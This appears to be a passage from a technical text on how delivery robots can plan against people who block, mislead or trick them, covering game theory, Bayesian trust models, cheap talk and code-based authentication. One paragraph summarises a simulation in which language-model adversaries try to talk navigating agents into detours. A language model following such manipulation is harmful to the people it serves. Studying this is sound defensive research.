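Most research on robots facing an intelligent opponent is about patrols, in which robots guard a fence or perimeter against intruders. Agmon's *Robotic Strategic Behavior in Adversarial Environments* reviews this work and distinguishes strategic opponents, who respond to the robots' policy, from fixed threats, which don't.

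When there is no intruder, a good patrol visits every point as often as possible, and the policies that achieve this are predictable. An intruder who knows the policy and the robots' positions can enter wherever detection is least likely. Against such an intruder, the robots have to move at random, with probabilities that maximize the chance of detection at the point where it is lowest. Agmon reports that planners can compute such a policy efficiently for a straight fence or a closed loop. Game theorists call this a leader-follower game because the robots commit to a policy and the intruder responds to it.

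An intruder who knows nothing about the robots' patrol policy is equally likely to enter at any point where there is no robot. The best patrol against this intruder is the ordinary one that visits every point as often as possible, so the robots can act as if there were no intruder.

The same holds in the two-route example. Suppose an opponent is present with probability p and, knowing nothing about the robot, picks a route by tossing a coin. When the opponent is present, either route averages 20 minutes. Over all days, the short route averages 10 + 10p minutes and the long route 15 + 5p, so the short route is better for every p below 1. The robot should therefore take the short route, as it would with no opponent, even if the opponent is there nine days in ten.

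How much people can learn about a delivery robot matters as much as how many of them are hostile. Someone who meets the robot once knows very little about its policy, but a neighbour who sees it pass every evening can learn its usual route in a week.

Agmon also describes a problem closer to delivery, in which a robot must reach a safe place before a moving opponent catches it. Neither side has full information about the other. The robot chooses its path at random and revises it if it sees the opponent. But Agmon cautions that standard game theory applies only partly to robots, because they move continuously and are uncertain about what they perceive.

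### A mixture of types

On most days, nobody is lying in wait. A Bayesian game takes this into account by giving each type of person, including harmless ones, a prior probability P(θ), where θ stands for the type. The planner minimises the average cost over all types:

min over π of Σ P(θ) C(π, σ_θ)

Here π is the robot's policy, σ_θ is how a person of type θ behaves, and C is the resulting cost. For a type that responds to the robot, σ_θ is that person's best reply to π.

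Suppose there are only two possibilities. With probability p, an opponent is present who knows the robot's policy but not today's draw, and otherwise nobody is. If nobody is there, a robot that takes the short route with probability x averages 10x + 15(1 − x) = 15 − 5x minutes. If the opponent is there and x is at least 1/3, they do best by waiting on the short route, and the trip averages 15 + 15x. Weighting the two cases by 1 − p and p gives:

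average time = 15 − 5x + 20px = 15 + (20p − 5)x

If p is below 0.25, the bracket is negative, so the average falls as x rises and the robot should always take the short route. If p is above 0.25, the average rises with x, so the robot should lower x to 1/3. Below 1/3, the opponent moves to the long route, and lowering x further makes the average trip longer. The lowest average is 10 + 20p minutes for p below 0.25 and 13.3 + 6.7p minutes for p above it.

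The threshold is the same as in the chance model because an informed opponent always waits on the short route if the robot always goes there. The two models lead to different plans only above p = 0.25. At p = 0.4, a robot that plans with the chance model always takes the long route. An informed opponent follows it there, so its trips average 19 minutes, compared with 16 under the mixed strategy.

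Some people who lie in wait always stand on the short route out of habit, whatever the robot does, while others are informed. The next table gives average times for different proportions of habitual and informed people when somebody lies in wait on half of all days.

| Who is out on half of the days | Always short | Short one time in three | Always long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always an informed opponent | 20 min | 16.7 min | 20 min |
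| A habitual person on four of every five such days, otherwise an informed opponent | 20 min | 16.7 min | 16 min |
| Always a habitual person | 20 min | 16.7 min | 15 min |

As at the courtyard gate, a robot that always takes the same route will record the same log in all three cases. But the best policy is to randomise in the top row and take the long route in the other two. So when the overall rate of interference is high, that rate is not enough to choose a policy. The choice also depends on how many of the people interfering adapt, which the robot can measure only by varying its route. A single ambush on the long route would show that the person is not purely habitual.

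Because the type is a hidden part of the state, planning takes more computation as the number of types rises. A problem with ten physical states and six types has 60 combined states, more than the few dozen that exact methods can usually handle. The model also depends on a complete list of types. If two friends decide to cover both routes, no type in the example describes them, and a planner restricted to those types will treat them as whichever type fits their behaviour best, even if the fit is poor.

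Another difficulty with treating informed types as players in a game is that the standard theory assumes both sides agree on the prior and know that they agree. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* (Rios, Rios Insua and Banks, 2009) criticises this assumption as strict and unrealistic. The assumption is hard to defend for delivery robots, because a teenager planning a prank doesn't know what prior the robot's designer chose.

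### Adversarial risk analysis

Rios and colleagues propose an alternative, adversarial risk analysis, which still models the opponent's reasoning but does not require both sides to share the same assumptions. *Adversarial risk analysis* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2022) gives an overview of the method. The analyst states beliefs about what the opponent wants, what they can do and how they reason, then solves the decision problem from the opponent's side. This gives a probability for each action the opponent might take, and the analyst chooses the best response to those probabilities.

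In the two-route example, the planner first has to consider the choice from the point of view of the person lying in wait. If the robot takes the route where the person is waiting, it is delayed by 20 minutes on the short route or 10 on the long one. Let g be the person's estimate of the probability that the robot will take the short route. They expect to cause a delay of 20g minutes by waiting on the short route and 10(1 − g) minutes by waiting on the long one, so they wait on the short route if g is above 1/3.

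The value of g is unknown. If the planner treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, g is above 1/3 with probability 2/3, which is the probability that the person waits on the short route. If someone is out with probability p, the short route takes an average of 10 + 20 × (2/3)p = 10 + 13.3p minutes, and the long route takes 15 + 10 × (1/3)p = 15 + 3.3p. The two averages are equal at p = 0.5.

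The robot should keep to the short route until p reaches 0.5. The threshold is 0.25 against a fully informed opponent and 1 against one who knows nothing. The 0.5 threshold falls in between because the planner assumes that the person has some idea of the robot's habits, but the accuracy of that idea is unknown.

The same procedure can include uncertainty about how the person reasons. Subramanian and Bhattacharjya (2017), in *A cognitive assistant for risk identification and modeling*, note that an opponent might act at random, look for a game-theoretic equilibrium, or think a limited number of steps ahead. The planner can solve the problem once for each possibility and weight the answers. The total computation is the amount needed to solve the person's problem once, multiplied by the number of combinations the planner tries. This is manageable for a choice between two hiding places but grows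 quickly for a long sequence of moves.

The main weakness is that the probabilities come from the designer's judgement, and they hold only until the person learns how the robot responds to them. A robot using this method against an opponent who is certain to be out would take the long route every time and expect an average of 25 − 10 × (2/3) = 18.3 minutes. If the person notices, they will wait on the long route, and every trip will take 25 minutes.

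Some researchers have applied the method to robots. *An adversarial risk analysis model for a decision agent facing multiple users* (Esteban, Rázuri and Insua, 2012) gives an agent models that forecast the behaviour of several users, and sketches an implementation on a robot meant to teach and entertain. *Designing Autonomous Social Agents under the Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework* (Esteban and Ríos Insua) outlines solutions for other settings in which an agent deals with people and other agents. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) extends the method to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy by trial and error. This work shows how to set up the calculation for a robot, but it gives little evidence of how accurate the forecasts would be for people on a street who want the robot to fail.

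### An opponent who models the robot

A person may try to work out what the robot believes, and the robot can take that into account. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) does this with the interactive POMDP, a POMDP whose hidden state also contains a model of the other agent, including that agent's beliefs.

Those beliefs may be about the robot's beliefs, which may be about the person's beliefs, and so on. To stop this from going on forever, designers set a highest level. Shinde, Doshi and Setayeshfar (2020), in *Active Deception using Factored Interactive POMDPs to Recognize Cyber Attacker's Intent*, write the levels out from the bottom:

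IS_0 = S, and IS_l = S × M_(l−1)

IS_l is the set of states that an agent at level l considers. S contains the physical states, and M_(l−1) contains the possible models of an opponent at level l−1. An agent at level 0 doesn't model its opponent's reasoning. An agent at level 1 models an opponent at level 0, and an agent at level 2 models an opponent at level 1.

After each action a and observation o, the planner updates its belief about the physical state s and the person's model m together. If h is the person's action, the update is:

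b'(s', m') ∝ Σ b(s, m) P(h | m) T(s' | s, a, h) O(o | s', a, h) P(m' | m, a, h, s')

The sum runs over the old states, the old models and the person's possible actions. The first, third and fourth factors serve the same purpose as in an ordinary POMDP. P(h | m) is the probability that a person with model m takes action h, and the last factor describes how that person's beliefs change with what they see.

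The levels lead to different choices in the two-route example:

| Level | Who | What they expect | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Robot | Nobody in the way | Takes the short route |
| 1 | Person | A level-0 robot | Waits on the short route |
| 2 | Robot | A level-1 person | Takes the long route |
| 3 | Person | A level-2 robot | Waits on the long route |
| 4 | Robot | A level-3 person | Takes the short route |

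Reasoning exactly one level above the person works well. A level-2 robot takes 15 minutes against a level-1 person, compared with 20 for the mixed strategy from the zero-sum game, but it takes 25 against a level-3 person. A level-4 robot takes 10 minutes against a level-3 person but 30 against a level-1 person, so more reasoning can make the result worse.

If the robot is unsure of the opponent's level, it can weight each level by its probability. Suppose the opponent is certain to be out, and is at level 1 with probability r and at level 3 otherwise. The long route then averages 15r + 25(1 − r) = 25 − 10r minutes, and the short route averages 10 + 20r. The long route is faster on average if r is above 0.5, and at r = 0.8 it averages 17 minutes. This is 3 minutes less than the mixed strategy's guarantee, but only if the estimate of 0.8 is right.

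*Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (Brooks and Szafir, 2019) summarises earlier experiments on how many steps of reasoning people take. In competitive games, people tend to model the other player and go no further, which is level 1 in the table. They can move up a level when they notice that an opponent is reasoning about them, but there are diminishing returns beyond that next level. This supports using a level-2 robot against strangers. It is riskier against a regular opponent, who has time to notice that the robot has started to avoid the short route.

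Brooks and Szafir also tested whether a person's movements reveal what they think of a robot. In an online study, 102 participants moved a character across a grid past a virtual agent. In each trial, the agent stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed goal or chased the participant, who knew which behavior to expect. The planner could infer some information about participants' mental model of the agent from how they moved, but the estimates were noisy. The participants only wanted to get past the agent, so the study doesn't show how well the method would work on someone who moves deceptively.

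The amount of computation is the biggest obstacle. If the robot considers five models of the person, each containing five models of the robot, each containing five models of the person, there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 models at the deepest level, and each needs its own solution. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show that when nesting has no limit, a planner can compute approximations that approach the optimal solution but never reach it. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) reduces the work by tracking a random sample of possible states and nested beliefs. Sampling makes the belief easier to maintain, but the number of policies to compare remains a problem.

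Shinde and colleagues built software that defends a decoy computer against three types of attacker, using a model with 4,608 physical states. They made the model solvable by keeping the defender at level 1 and splitting the state into 11 variables. In simulations and on a real computer, the software recognised attackers' intentions much better than common decoy strategies did. A delivery robot's planner would have to handle continuous movement and many people at once, with less time to decide.

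### Caution in the right places

Two compromises avoid both full worst-case planning and nested beliefs. One limits worst-case predictions to the moments when a mistake could hurt somebody. Lo, Fernandez and colleagues, in *Towards Safe Motion Planning in Human Workspaces*, call this "planning carefully only when it matters". Their planner uses an ordinary prediction of what pedestrians will do until the last step T before the risk of a collision ends. Only for that step does it assume that the person makes the worst possible move. Written with costs, the planner minimises:

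E[c_0 + … + c_(T−1)] + max over the person's actions of C_T

E[…] is the expected cost under the ordinary prediction, and C_T is the cost of the last step. The planner discards any movement where a plausible change in a pedestrian's speed could bring them within 0.8 metres of the robot while it is moving faster than 0.3 metres per second.

Lo and colleagues tested the planner in simulation with cooperative, cautious and aggressive pedestrians, based on people they had watched around a robot in a public atrium. In 20 trials with three pedestrians crossing the robot's path, the planner lost an average of 3.2 seconds. A planner always based on the worst case lost 5.0 seconds, and one designed for cooperative pedestrians, with an emergency check only while driving, lost 3.4. None of the three hit anybody, but the last would have collided in 70% of trials without its emergency check. With so few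 trials, the difference between 3.2 and 3.4 seconds could easily be chance, but the gain over constant worst-case planning is much larger.

However, the planner doesn't account for deliberate opponents. Lo and colleagues assume that the robot and a pedestrian stop interacting once they have passed each other, and they note that this doesn't hold for adversaries. If a protester moves along with the robot, the interaction never ends. The method keeps the robot from hitting the protester but doesn't plan how to get away.

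The other compromise applies when the planner knows what an opponent wants but not how they will go about it. In *TAB-Fields*, Puthumanaillam, Song and colleagues (2024) argue that nested models quickly become too expensive and that worst-case planning can be too cautious. Their method starts from Q, a probability for every path that is physically possible. It then finds the distribution closest to Q that also satisfies what the planner knows about the opponent's mission, such as a place they must reach before a deadline:

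P*(path) = (1/Z) Q(path) exp(−λ · f(path))

The function f records which mission requirements a path meets. The weights λ are set so that the distribution satisfies those requirements, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because the method adds as few assumptions as possible to the known facts, it doesn't commit the planner to one guess about the opponent's policy.

Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested this with small wheeled robots. One robot tried to intercept an opponent that it could see only at certain checkpoints. When the opponent's mission was to reach a checkpoint within five seconds, it succeeded in 13% of runs against this method, 78% against a planner that expected it to take the shortest path, and 65% against one that learned its behaviour from data. On the most complicated missions, the opponent succeeded in 31% of runs against this method and 80% against the best alternative.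 The method needed about 1.4 times as much computing time as the standard planner it was built on.

None of the missions was to trick the robot, and the planner was given each mission in advance. It might be reasonable to assume that a known protester wants to block a delivery robot, but not that a stranger on the corner does. The answer also depends on how the designer sets up Q. Suppose the two-route map has one hiding place on the short route and two on the long one. If Q gives each hiding place equal probability, an opponent who is certain to be out waits on the short route with probability 1/3, and the short route averages 16.7 minutes while the long one averages 21.7. If Q gives each route equal probability, both average 20 minutes.

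On a street with an ordinary rate of interference (p = 0.02), the chance model, the mixture of types and adversarial risk analysis all choose the short route. It therefore makes sense to start with the chance model, which is the simplest, use worst-case planning only for possible collisions, and add an informed type only where the logs show that somebody keeps coming back and adapts.

### Who pays for caution

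If the robot plans for more opposition than it actually faces, the resulting delays fall mostly on people who did nothing wrong. Suppose an informed opponent is present on 20 of 1,000 trips, and the robot uses the mixed strategy on all 1,000. Compared with always taking the short route, this saves the customers on those 20 trips 10 minutes each, or 200 minutes in total. The other 980 customers wait an average of 3.3 minutes longer, which adds about 3,270 minutes, more than 16 times the time saved.

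Customers at least chose to use the service, and the company can compensate them with a refund or a lower fee, but pedestrians have no such arrangement. If the planner treats everyone who stops in front of the robot as an opponent, and only 1 in 51 is, as in the earlier example, then 50 harmless people face an alarm or an abrupt manoeuvre for each person who meant to interfere. Residents can also suffer for a neighbour's behaviour. If a robot avoids a street because of one protester, everyone who lives there gets later deliveries, and the next street gets more traffic.

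The designer partly decides who waits when setting the costs in the model. Lo and colleagues show three versions of their planner that differ only in how they weight the robot's time against other people's. The version that favors other people always waits until the pedestrian has passed. The version that favors the robot gets furthest along its route, but it gets in the pedestrian's way more than the version that weights everyone equally. All three avoided a collision in their example, so a rule against collisions doesn't settle who should wait.

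When the robot is unsure whether someone is trying to stop it, it is fairer for the robot to wait or take the long route, and for the company to cover the expense, than to inconvenience the pedestrian. The company earns money from the trip and the customer gets a meal, while the person walking past gets neither. There is still a case for sharing the burden, because pedestrians make room for each other all the time and a robot that always gives way may block the sidewalk for longer. But measures that impose on a pedestrian, even mildly, should need much stronger evidence that this particular person is trying to stop the robot.

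## Deciding whether to believe what a bystander says

When a bystander tells the robot that a door is closed, the robot learns something about both the door and the speaker. Research on robots that ask for help mostly deals with what the robot learns about its surroundings, and it usually assumes that the people the robot asks mean well.

### Helpers who make mistakes

*Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011) extends the POMDP to a robot that can ask office workers where it is. Each worker has an availability α, the probability of answering, and an accuracy η, the probability that an answer is correct. If α is 0.7 and η is 0.9, the robot gets a correct answer 63% of the time, a wrong one 7% of the time and no answer 30% of the time. The model also penalizes the robot for interrupting a worker, but only if the worker answers.

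Because asking is one of the robot's possible actions, the planner can choose a route partly for the people along it. On a map of a university building with 37 offices, it chose a longer route past workers who were more often available. The model also reflects that a robot can average repeated readings from a noisy camera, but asking the same person again normally produces the same answer.

The robot learns α and η from experience. In one simulated test with two helpers, it estimated their availability at 67% and 41%, when the true values were 70% and 40%. The estimates took 1,000 to 2,000 runs to settle. A delivery robot will never ask one stranger that many questions, so it would have to learn averages for a street or a time of day.

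Other models add detail about the helper. Rosenthal and Veloso surveyed potential helpers about how far they would go and how often they would help, then used the answers to plan where the robot should look for someone (*Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*). Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues model people's helpfulness because a robot that asks too often annoys them and one that asks too rarely may fail (*Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*). *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) includes the human operator's expertise in the hidden state. The navigation agent in *Ask to Evolve* (2026) asks a guide for directions. In simulation, the guide is a separate AI model that can see the reference route.

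Accuracy, helpfulness and expertise describe how good the help is, but not what the helper wants. *Toward Mutual Trust Modeling in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) notes that researchers rarely study a robot's trust in its human partner. It argues that robots should have such trust in order to allow for human error, rather than deceit.

The difference between an honest mistake and a trick matters because an honest helper's errors don't depend on what is at stake. Suppose bystanders answer 100 questions and get 5 wrong. If the errors are random, an average of 0.5 wrong answers will fall among the 10 questions where a mistake would do the most harm. A trickster can give all 5 wrong answers to those 10 questions, so that half the answers there are false even though overall accuracy is still 95%.

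### The closed door

In this example with invented figures, the robot's route goes through a door that is closed 10% of the time, and a bystander is nearby. Of all bystanders, 95% are honest. When the door is closed, they say "closed" half the time, since many don't bother to speak. When it is open, they say "closed" by mistake 1% of the time. The other 5% of bystanders are tricksters, who say "closed" 90% of the time whether or not the door is closed.

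The table shows what happens in 100,000 such encounters.

| Bystander | Door | Encounters | Bystander says "closed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Closed | 9,500 | 4,750 |
| Honest | Open | 85,500 | 855 |
| Trickster | Closed | 500 | 450 |
| Trickster | Open | 4,500 | 4,050 |
| Total | | 100,000 | 10,105 |

The robot hears "closed" 10,105 times. The door is closed in 5,200 of those cases (51%), and the speaker is a trickster in 4,500 (45%). A robot that assumed everybody was honest would put the probability that the door is closed at 85%.

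The 51% is a weighted average of two probabilities. If the speaker is honest, the door is closed with probability 85%. If the speaker is a trickster, the probability is 10%, the same as before anyone spoke, because what a trickster says doesn't depend on the door.

Suppose that going up to the door to look takes 2 minutes and the detour takes 6. If the door is closed, the robot still has to take the detour, so looking takes 2 + 6p minutes on average, where p is the probability that the door is closed. At 51%, this is about 5.1 minutes, which is less than 6, so the robot looks. A robot that doesn't allow for tricksters uses 85%, which gives 7.1 minutes, so it takes the detour at once. Nearly half of those detours are unnecessary in this example.

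In general, if looking takes L minutes and the detour takes D, the robot should take the detour when p is above 1 − L/D, which is two thirds here. If looking took 5 minutes, the threshold would fall to one sixth, and even the suspicious robot would take the detour. The same reasoning applies to warnings of danger. If somebody shouts that a child is behind the robot, stopping to check takes only a few seconds, so the robot should do it even if most such warnings are pranks.

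With these figures, the suspicious robot should look if tricksters make up more than about 2% of bystanders, and believe the statement otherwise. In the earlier example where somebody interfered on 2% of trips, only 1 person in 2,500 was a trickster. At that rate, the probability that the door is closed would be 84%, so the robot should take the detour. Modelling tricksters therefore changes the decision only where they are fairly common, or where they are more likely than other people to approach the robot.

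### Who speaks up

In the example, tricksters are 5% of bystanders but 45% of those who say "closed". They almost always have a reason to speak, while an honest person usually has nothing to report. An honest bystander says "closed" in 5.9% of encounters, and a trickster is about 15 times as likely to say it.

The robot can reduce this imbalance by asking instead of waiting for someone to speak. Suppose asking makes honest people say "closed" 90% of the time when the door is closed, up from 50%, and nothing else changes. The share of tricksters among those who say "closed" then falls from 45% to 32%, and the probability that the door is closed rises to 65%, just short of the two thirds needed to justify the detour.

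The robot also does better to choose whom to ask than to rely on people who approach it. If tricksters are five times as likely as honest people to approach, they make up 21% of those who do. When someone who approaches says "closed", the door is closed only 25% of the time. A passerby the robot picks is less likely to be a trickster.

Even so, more than half of the people who say "closed" in the original example are honest, and most of them are right. The speaker loses nothing if the robot goes to look, and the robot can thank them whether or not it believes them.

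### Learning whom to trust

After looking at the door, the robot can also update its belief about the speaker. In the table, 4,050 tricksters and 855 honest people said "closed" when the door was open, so if the robot finds the door open, the speaker is a trickster with probability 83%. If the same person says "closed" on another day, the robot's estimate that the door is closed rises only from 10% to 11%. But about one in six people who were wrong made an honest mistake, so a single false statement is weak grounds for an alarm or a report.

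If the door is closed, the probability that the speaker is a trickster rises from 5% to 9%, even though the statement was true. This happens because honest people in the model often keep quiet, so speaking at all is slight evidence of being a trickster. A designer could correct this by adding a type for honest people who always speak up.

*Would a robot trust you?* (Vinanzi, Patacchiola and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that learns who is trustworthy from repeated encounters. Its design is based on a psychology experiment with 90 children aged three to five. Each child watched an adult give another adult correct or misleading advice about which of two boxes held a sticker, then received advice from the first adult. Only the five-year-olds distinguished helpers from tricksters.

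In the robot version, a person sat across a table from Pepper, a humanoid robot, put a sticker in one of two places, and then told the robot where to look. The researchers told each person to be either a helper, who always told the truth, or a trickster, who always lied. For the first six rounds with each person, the robot followed the advice blindly and recorded whether the sticker was there.

From these records it built a Bayesian network, a model that links uncertain quantities by conditional probabilities. Each person had a separate network with four variables:

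- what the person believes about the sticker's location
- what the person says
- what the robot believes
- where the robot looks

Modeling what a person believes lets the robot distinguish whether they are lying or mistaken. When a trickster says the sticker is at a, the robot infers that they probably believe it is at b.

After the six rounds, a helper and a trickster each said that the sticker was at location a. The robot assigned looking there a probability of 0.65 with the helper and 0.35 with the trickster, so it looked at location a with the helper and location b with the trickster, and found the sticker both times. A version that Vinanzi and colleagues designed to reason like a younger child assumed that people say what they believe. It assigned looking at location a a probability of 0.65 with both people, so the trickster fooled it.

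The demonstration was very small, with one helper, one trickster and two possible locations, and everyone followed a fixed role. Because the trickster always lied, their advice was as useful as a helper's once the robot learned to do the opposite. A real trickster could mix lies with truth, or be honest for a week so that the robot would trust a later lie.

The probabilities are also hard to use for planning. In this model, even a person who had told the truth in 10,000 rounds would have only a 0.75 probability of giving correct advice. This does no harm in the sticker task, where the robot just picks the more likely location. In the door example, the planner compares the probability with a threshold of two thirds, so such probabilities could lead to the wrong choice.

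For strangers, the robot creates a network from memories of other people. It gives each remembered event ε an importance:

v(ε) = | I(ε) − H | / (Δt + 1)

I(ε) measures how surprising the event was, H is the average surprise of the events the robot has stored for that person, and Δt is the time since the event. Older events count for less, and the robot stores the most surprising events two or three times. It then samples from these memories to predict what a new person will do. In simulations where each robot had already met eight people, robots tended to distrust the next person if they had mostly met tricksters and to trust that person if they had mostly met helpers.

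A delivery robot should use such a rule with caution. If it stores nine true statements once each and one lie three times, it will sample lies a quarter of the time, although only a tenth of the statements were false. It would then be too suspicious of the next stranger because of somebody else's prank. The blended estimate from earlier, which combines local counts with an overall rate, avoids this problem because it gives every event the same weight.

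To learn about individuals, a robot must also recognise them, which Pepper did by their faces. Using face recognition on everybody on a public sidewalk would seriously intrude on their privacy, and it would help little because most people meet the robot only once. Within a single encounter, however, the robot can remember that the person still next to it has already said something false.

Two of the researchers have since worked on *Can You Handle The Truth?* (Hellou, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025), which studies how people react when a robot corrects their false beliefs. This is relevant to a bystander who honestly thinks an open door is closed.

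*CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies deliberately bad directions in a simulation with language models, which are AI systems that read and write text. The simulation placed 150 software navigators and 100 adversaries in a simplified New York City. The adversaries tried to talk the navigators into passing billboards, and the navigators couldn't see who was an adversary. Over ten rounds of training, the share of navigators that reached their destination rose from 46.0% to 57.3%. Even in the round when the fewest navigators passed a billboard, 70.7% still did, and that was not the round in which 57.3% reached their destination.

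The navigators rejected more than 90% of the adversaries' suggestions to go straight to a billboard. Sinha and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining harm was delayed or indirect. The 70.7% includes every navigator that reached a billboard for any reason, so the adversaries may not have caused some of the visits. The result still suggests that how often a robot refuses a bad suggestion on the spot is not enough to measure its resistance to lies. When three other language models rated how far each navigator had resisted manipulation, their ratings agreed only slightly, which shows how hard it is to tell from a route whether a navigator was misled.

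### When talk carries no information

The trickster at the door said "closed" 90% of the time out of habit. A cleverer one would work out how the robot reacts to statements and choose what to say based on that. Suppose the robot knows it is talking to a trickster, the trickster knows whether the door is open, and the two are playing a zero-sum game, like the one over the two routes. The robot can believe the statement, assume the opposite or ignore it.

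| Robot's policy | Trickster's best reply | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Believe the statement | Always lie | 6.2 min |
| Assume the opposite | Always tell the truth | 6.2 min |
| Ignore it and look | Makes no difference | 2.6 min |

If the robot believes the statement, the trickster says "closed" when the door is open, and the robot takes 6 minutes. When the door is closed, the trickster says "open", and the robot takes 8. Since the door is open 90% of the time, the average is 6.2 minutes. Assuming the opposite of the statement gives the same average, because the trickster can switch to telling the truth. A robot that ignores the statement and always goes to look takes 2.6 minutes on average, whatever the trickster says.

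Economists call this cheap talk, meaning that the sender gives up nothing to send a message and can lie freely. An equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. If the messages carry no information, it is called a babbling equilibrium. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) states the general result that in a zero-sum game, both sides do as well in every equilibrium as they would if the messages meant nothing.

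Most people's interests partly match the robot's. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that an informed sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's reports only which range the truth falls in. They also showed that communication can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

For example, suppose a resident knows how crowded the courtyard is, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely. The robot wants to slow down by an amount equal to the crowding, while the resident always wants it to slow down by 0.1 more. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual slowdown and the one it prefers. If the robot believed exact figures, the resident would overstate the crowding by 0.1. If the robot subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, she would add more, so the robot can't trust an exact figure.

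The robot can believe a vaguer report. For example, the resident could say "quiet" when the crowding is below 0.3 and "busy" when it is above. The robot then slows down by the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "quiet" and 0.65 for "busy". When the crowding is exactly 0.3, the resident wants the robot to slow down by 0.4, which is equally far from both. She does better by saying "quiet" below 0.3 and "busy" above it, so she has no reason to lie.

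In Wolitzky's lecture, the boundary is (1 − 4b)/2, where b is the extra amount the resident wants. As b grows, the boundary falls and "quiet" covers a smaller range. When b reaches 0.25, the boundary is zero and she can no longer tell the robot anything it should believe. A robot can therefore learn something from an annoyed neighbour, as long as it asks a simple question and doesn't rely on the precise answer.

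### Checks, witnesses and the cost of lying

The simplest remedy is to check the statement against evidence that the speaker doesn't control. The robot can look at the door, but the fleet may already have better information. If another robot went through a few minutes ago, the probability that the door is closed might be 2% instead of 10%. If a bystander then says "closed", the probability rises only to 16%, well below the threshold for taking the detour.

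A second witness can help even more, though asking the first person again adds nothing. In the original example, if a second bystander who has nothing to do with the first also says "closed", the probability that the door is closed rises from 51% to 91%, and the robot should take the detour without looking.

But two friends can agree on a lie. Suppose that 5% of pairs are tricksters who always back each other up, and together say "closed" 90% of the time. The other 95% are honest people who speak independently at the usual rates. If both members of a pair say "closed", there is only a 41% chance that the door is closed, which is lower than after a single statement. This is because two tricksters are much more likely to both speak up than two honest people are. The robot should therefore pick its second witness from outside the first one's group.

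Wolitzky describes a way to use disagreement between witnesses, drawn from economic theory. A receiver questions two informed senders and, if their answers differ, takes an action that both of them dislike, so both do best by telling the truth. He notes that assuming such an action exists isn't necessarily realistic. A delivery robot would struggle to find one, since a prankster may enjoy whatever it does next. If two bystanders disagree, the robot can go and look for itself.

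Penalizing lies can also make messages more informative. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models a sender who incurs a penalty of k × C, where C grows with the size of the lie and k scales the penalty. When k is zero, the model reduces to cheap talk. As k grows, messages come closer to the truth. At intermediate values of k, senders still exaggerate, but the receiver expects this and discounts what they say.

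Kartik lists three sources of such costs. The first is the penalty if a check exposes the lie. Lying is worthwhile only if the gain is greater than the probability of detection times the penalty. A stranger who will be gone before the robot reaches the door faces no penalty, so checking protects the robot but doesn't deter the liar. A customer who sends a false report through an account risks having the account suspended. Another source is the effort of making a lie convincing, and saying "it's closed" takes almost none.

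Many people also dislike lying even when nobody can catch them, but they may dislike it less when dealing with a machine. In *Can robots trust us?*, Diana, Hortensius and Kret (2025) tested people with a coin-toss game that tempts players to cheat. Participants played against a human, a machine-like robot and an on-screen character. In preliminary results, the 200 European participants were more honest towards the human. The 75 Japanese participants were about equally dishonest towards all three.

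The European result is a reason not to estimate the share of honest bystanders from studies in which people talk to people, although cheating in such games for personal benefit differs from sending a robot the wrong way for fun. The difference between the two groups also suggests that an estimate from one country may not apply in another.

### Claims about who somebody is

All of these methods are for claims about the world, such as whether a door is closed or a sidewalk is busy. The robot can infer how likely such a claim is to be true, act on that probability, and usually recover if the claim is false. But a person who says "I'm the customer" is claiming a right to the cargo. The robot needs to authenticate this claim by requiring proof that only the customer should be able to give.

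Estimating a bystander's honesty works badly because a thief says the same words as a customer and can learn which tone of voice or details make the robot more likely to believe them. A mistake also can't be undone. Using the customer's app or a code avoids the problem, because the robot doesn't have to judge how believable the person seems. In the theory's terms, the code is verifiable information, a message that someone without the code can send only by luck.

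Suppose impostors approach the robot on 20 of 10,000 deliveries. If it judges people by their voice and behaviour and spots half of the impostors, it loses 10 orders. If it also wrongly rejects 1% of real customers, about 100 people will have trouble getting their food. If the robot instead requires a random four-digit code and allows three attempts, each impostor has a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing it, so the expected loss is 0.006 orders. A customer who mistypes the code can try again or open the bin from the app.

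A code proves only that the person has it. Someone else might read it over the customer's shoulder, and a customer whose phone has died may not have it. If the customer doesn't have the code, the remote operator should contact them through the account or send the robot back with the order. Operators shouldn't open the bin because a person on camera sounds sincere, since they would be guessing just as the robot would.

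The rule also covers requests that don't mention the cargo. If a bystander says that the customer has moved to another entrance, the robot should wait for the change to arrive through the customer's account. If someone claims to be a technician and asks the robot to follow them, they should have to prove their role through the company's system. The robot should also treat a notice taped to the door as an unproven claim, and in that case there is nobody present to question.

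Some people make both kinds of claim at once. A man in a uniform might say the entrance is closed and offer to take the parcel inside. The robot can go and look at the entrance, and keep the bin locked until somebody enters the code.

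## Planning when people exploit what the robot learns or reveals

People can mislead the robot without speaking, because it also draws conclusions from how they move. In an example with invented figures, a robot is trying to overtake a man on a narrow sidewalk. He stopped in front of it earlier, so the planner assigns a 25% probability that he is a blocker who will step into its path again. The designer has assumed that, in any second, a blocker is half as likely as a passer-by to walk normally. Each second of normal walking therefore halves the odds that he is a blocker. After three seconds, the odds have fallen from 1:3 to 1:24, a probability of 4%. The planner ignores any type below 5%, so the robot speeds up, and the man steps in front of it.

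The robot applied Bayes' rule correctly, but its observation model was wrong. A blocker who understands the robot will walk just like a passer-by until he acts, so those three seconds of normal walking were no evidence and the probability should have stayed at 25%. But if the model were corrected this way, the robot could learn nothing from normal walking and would creep along behind everyone who had ever stopped in front of it.

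### The Deception Game

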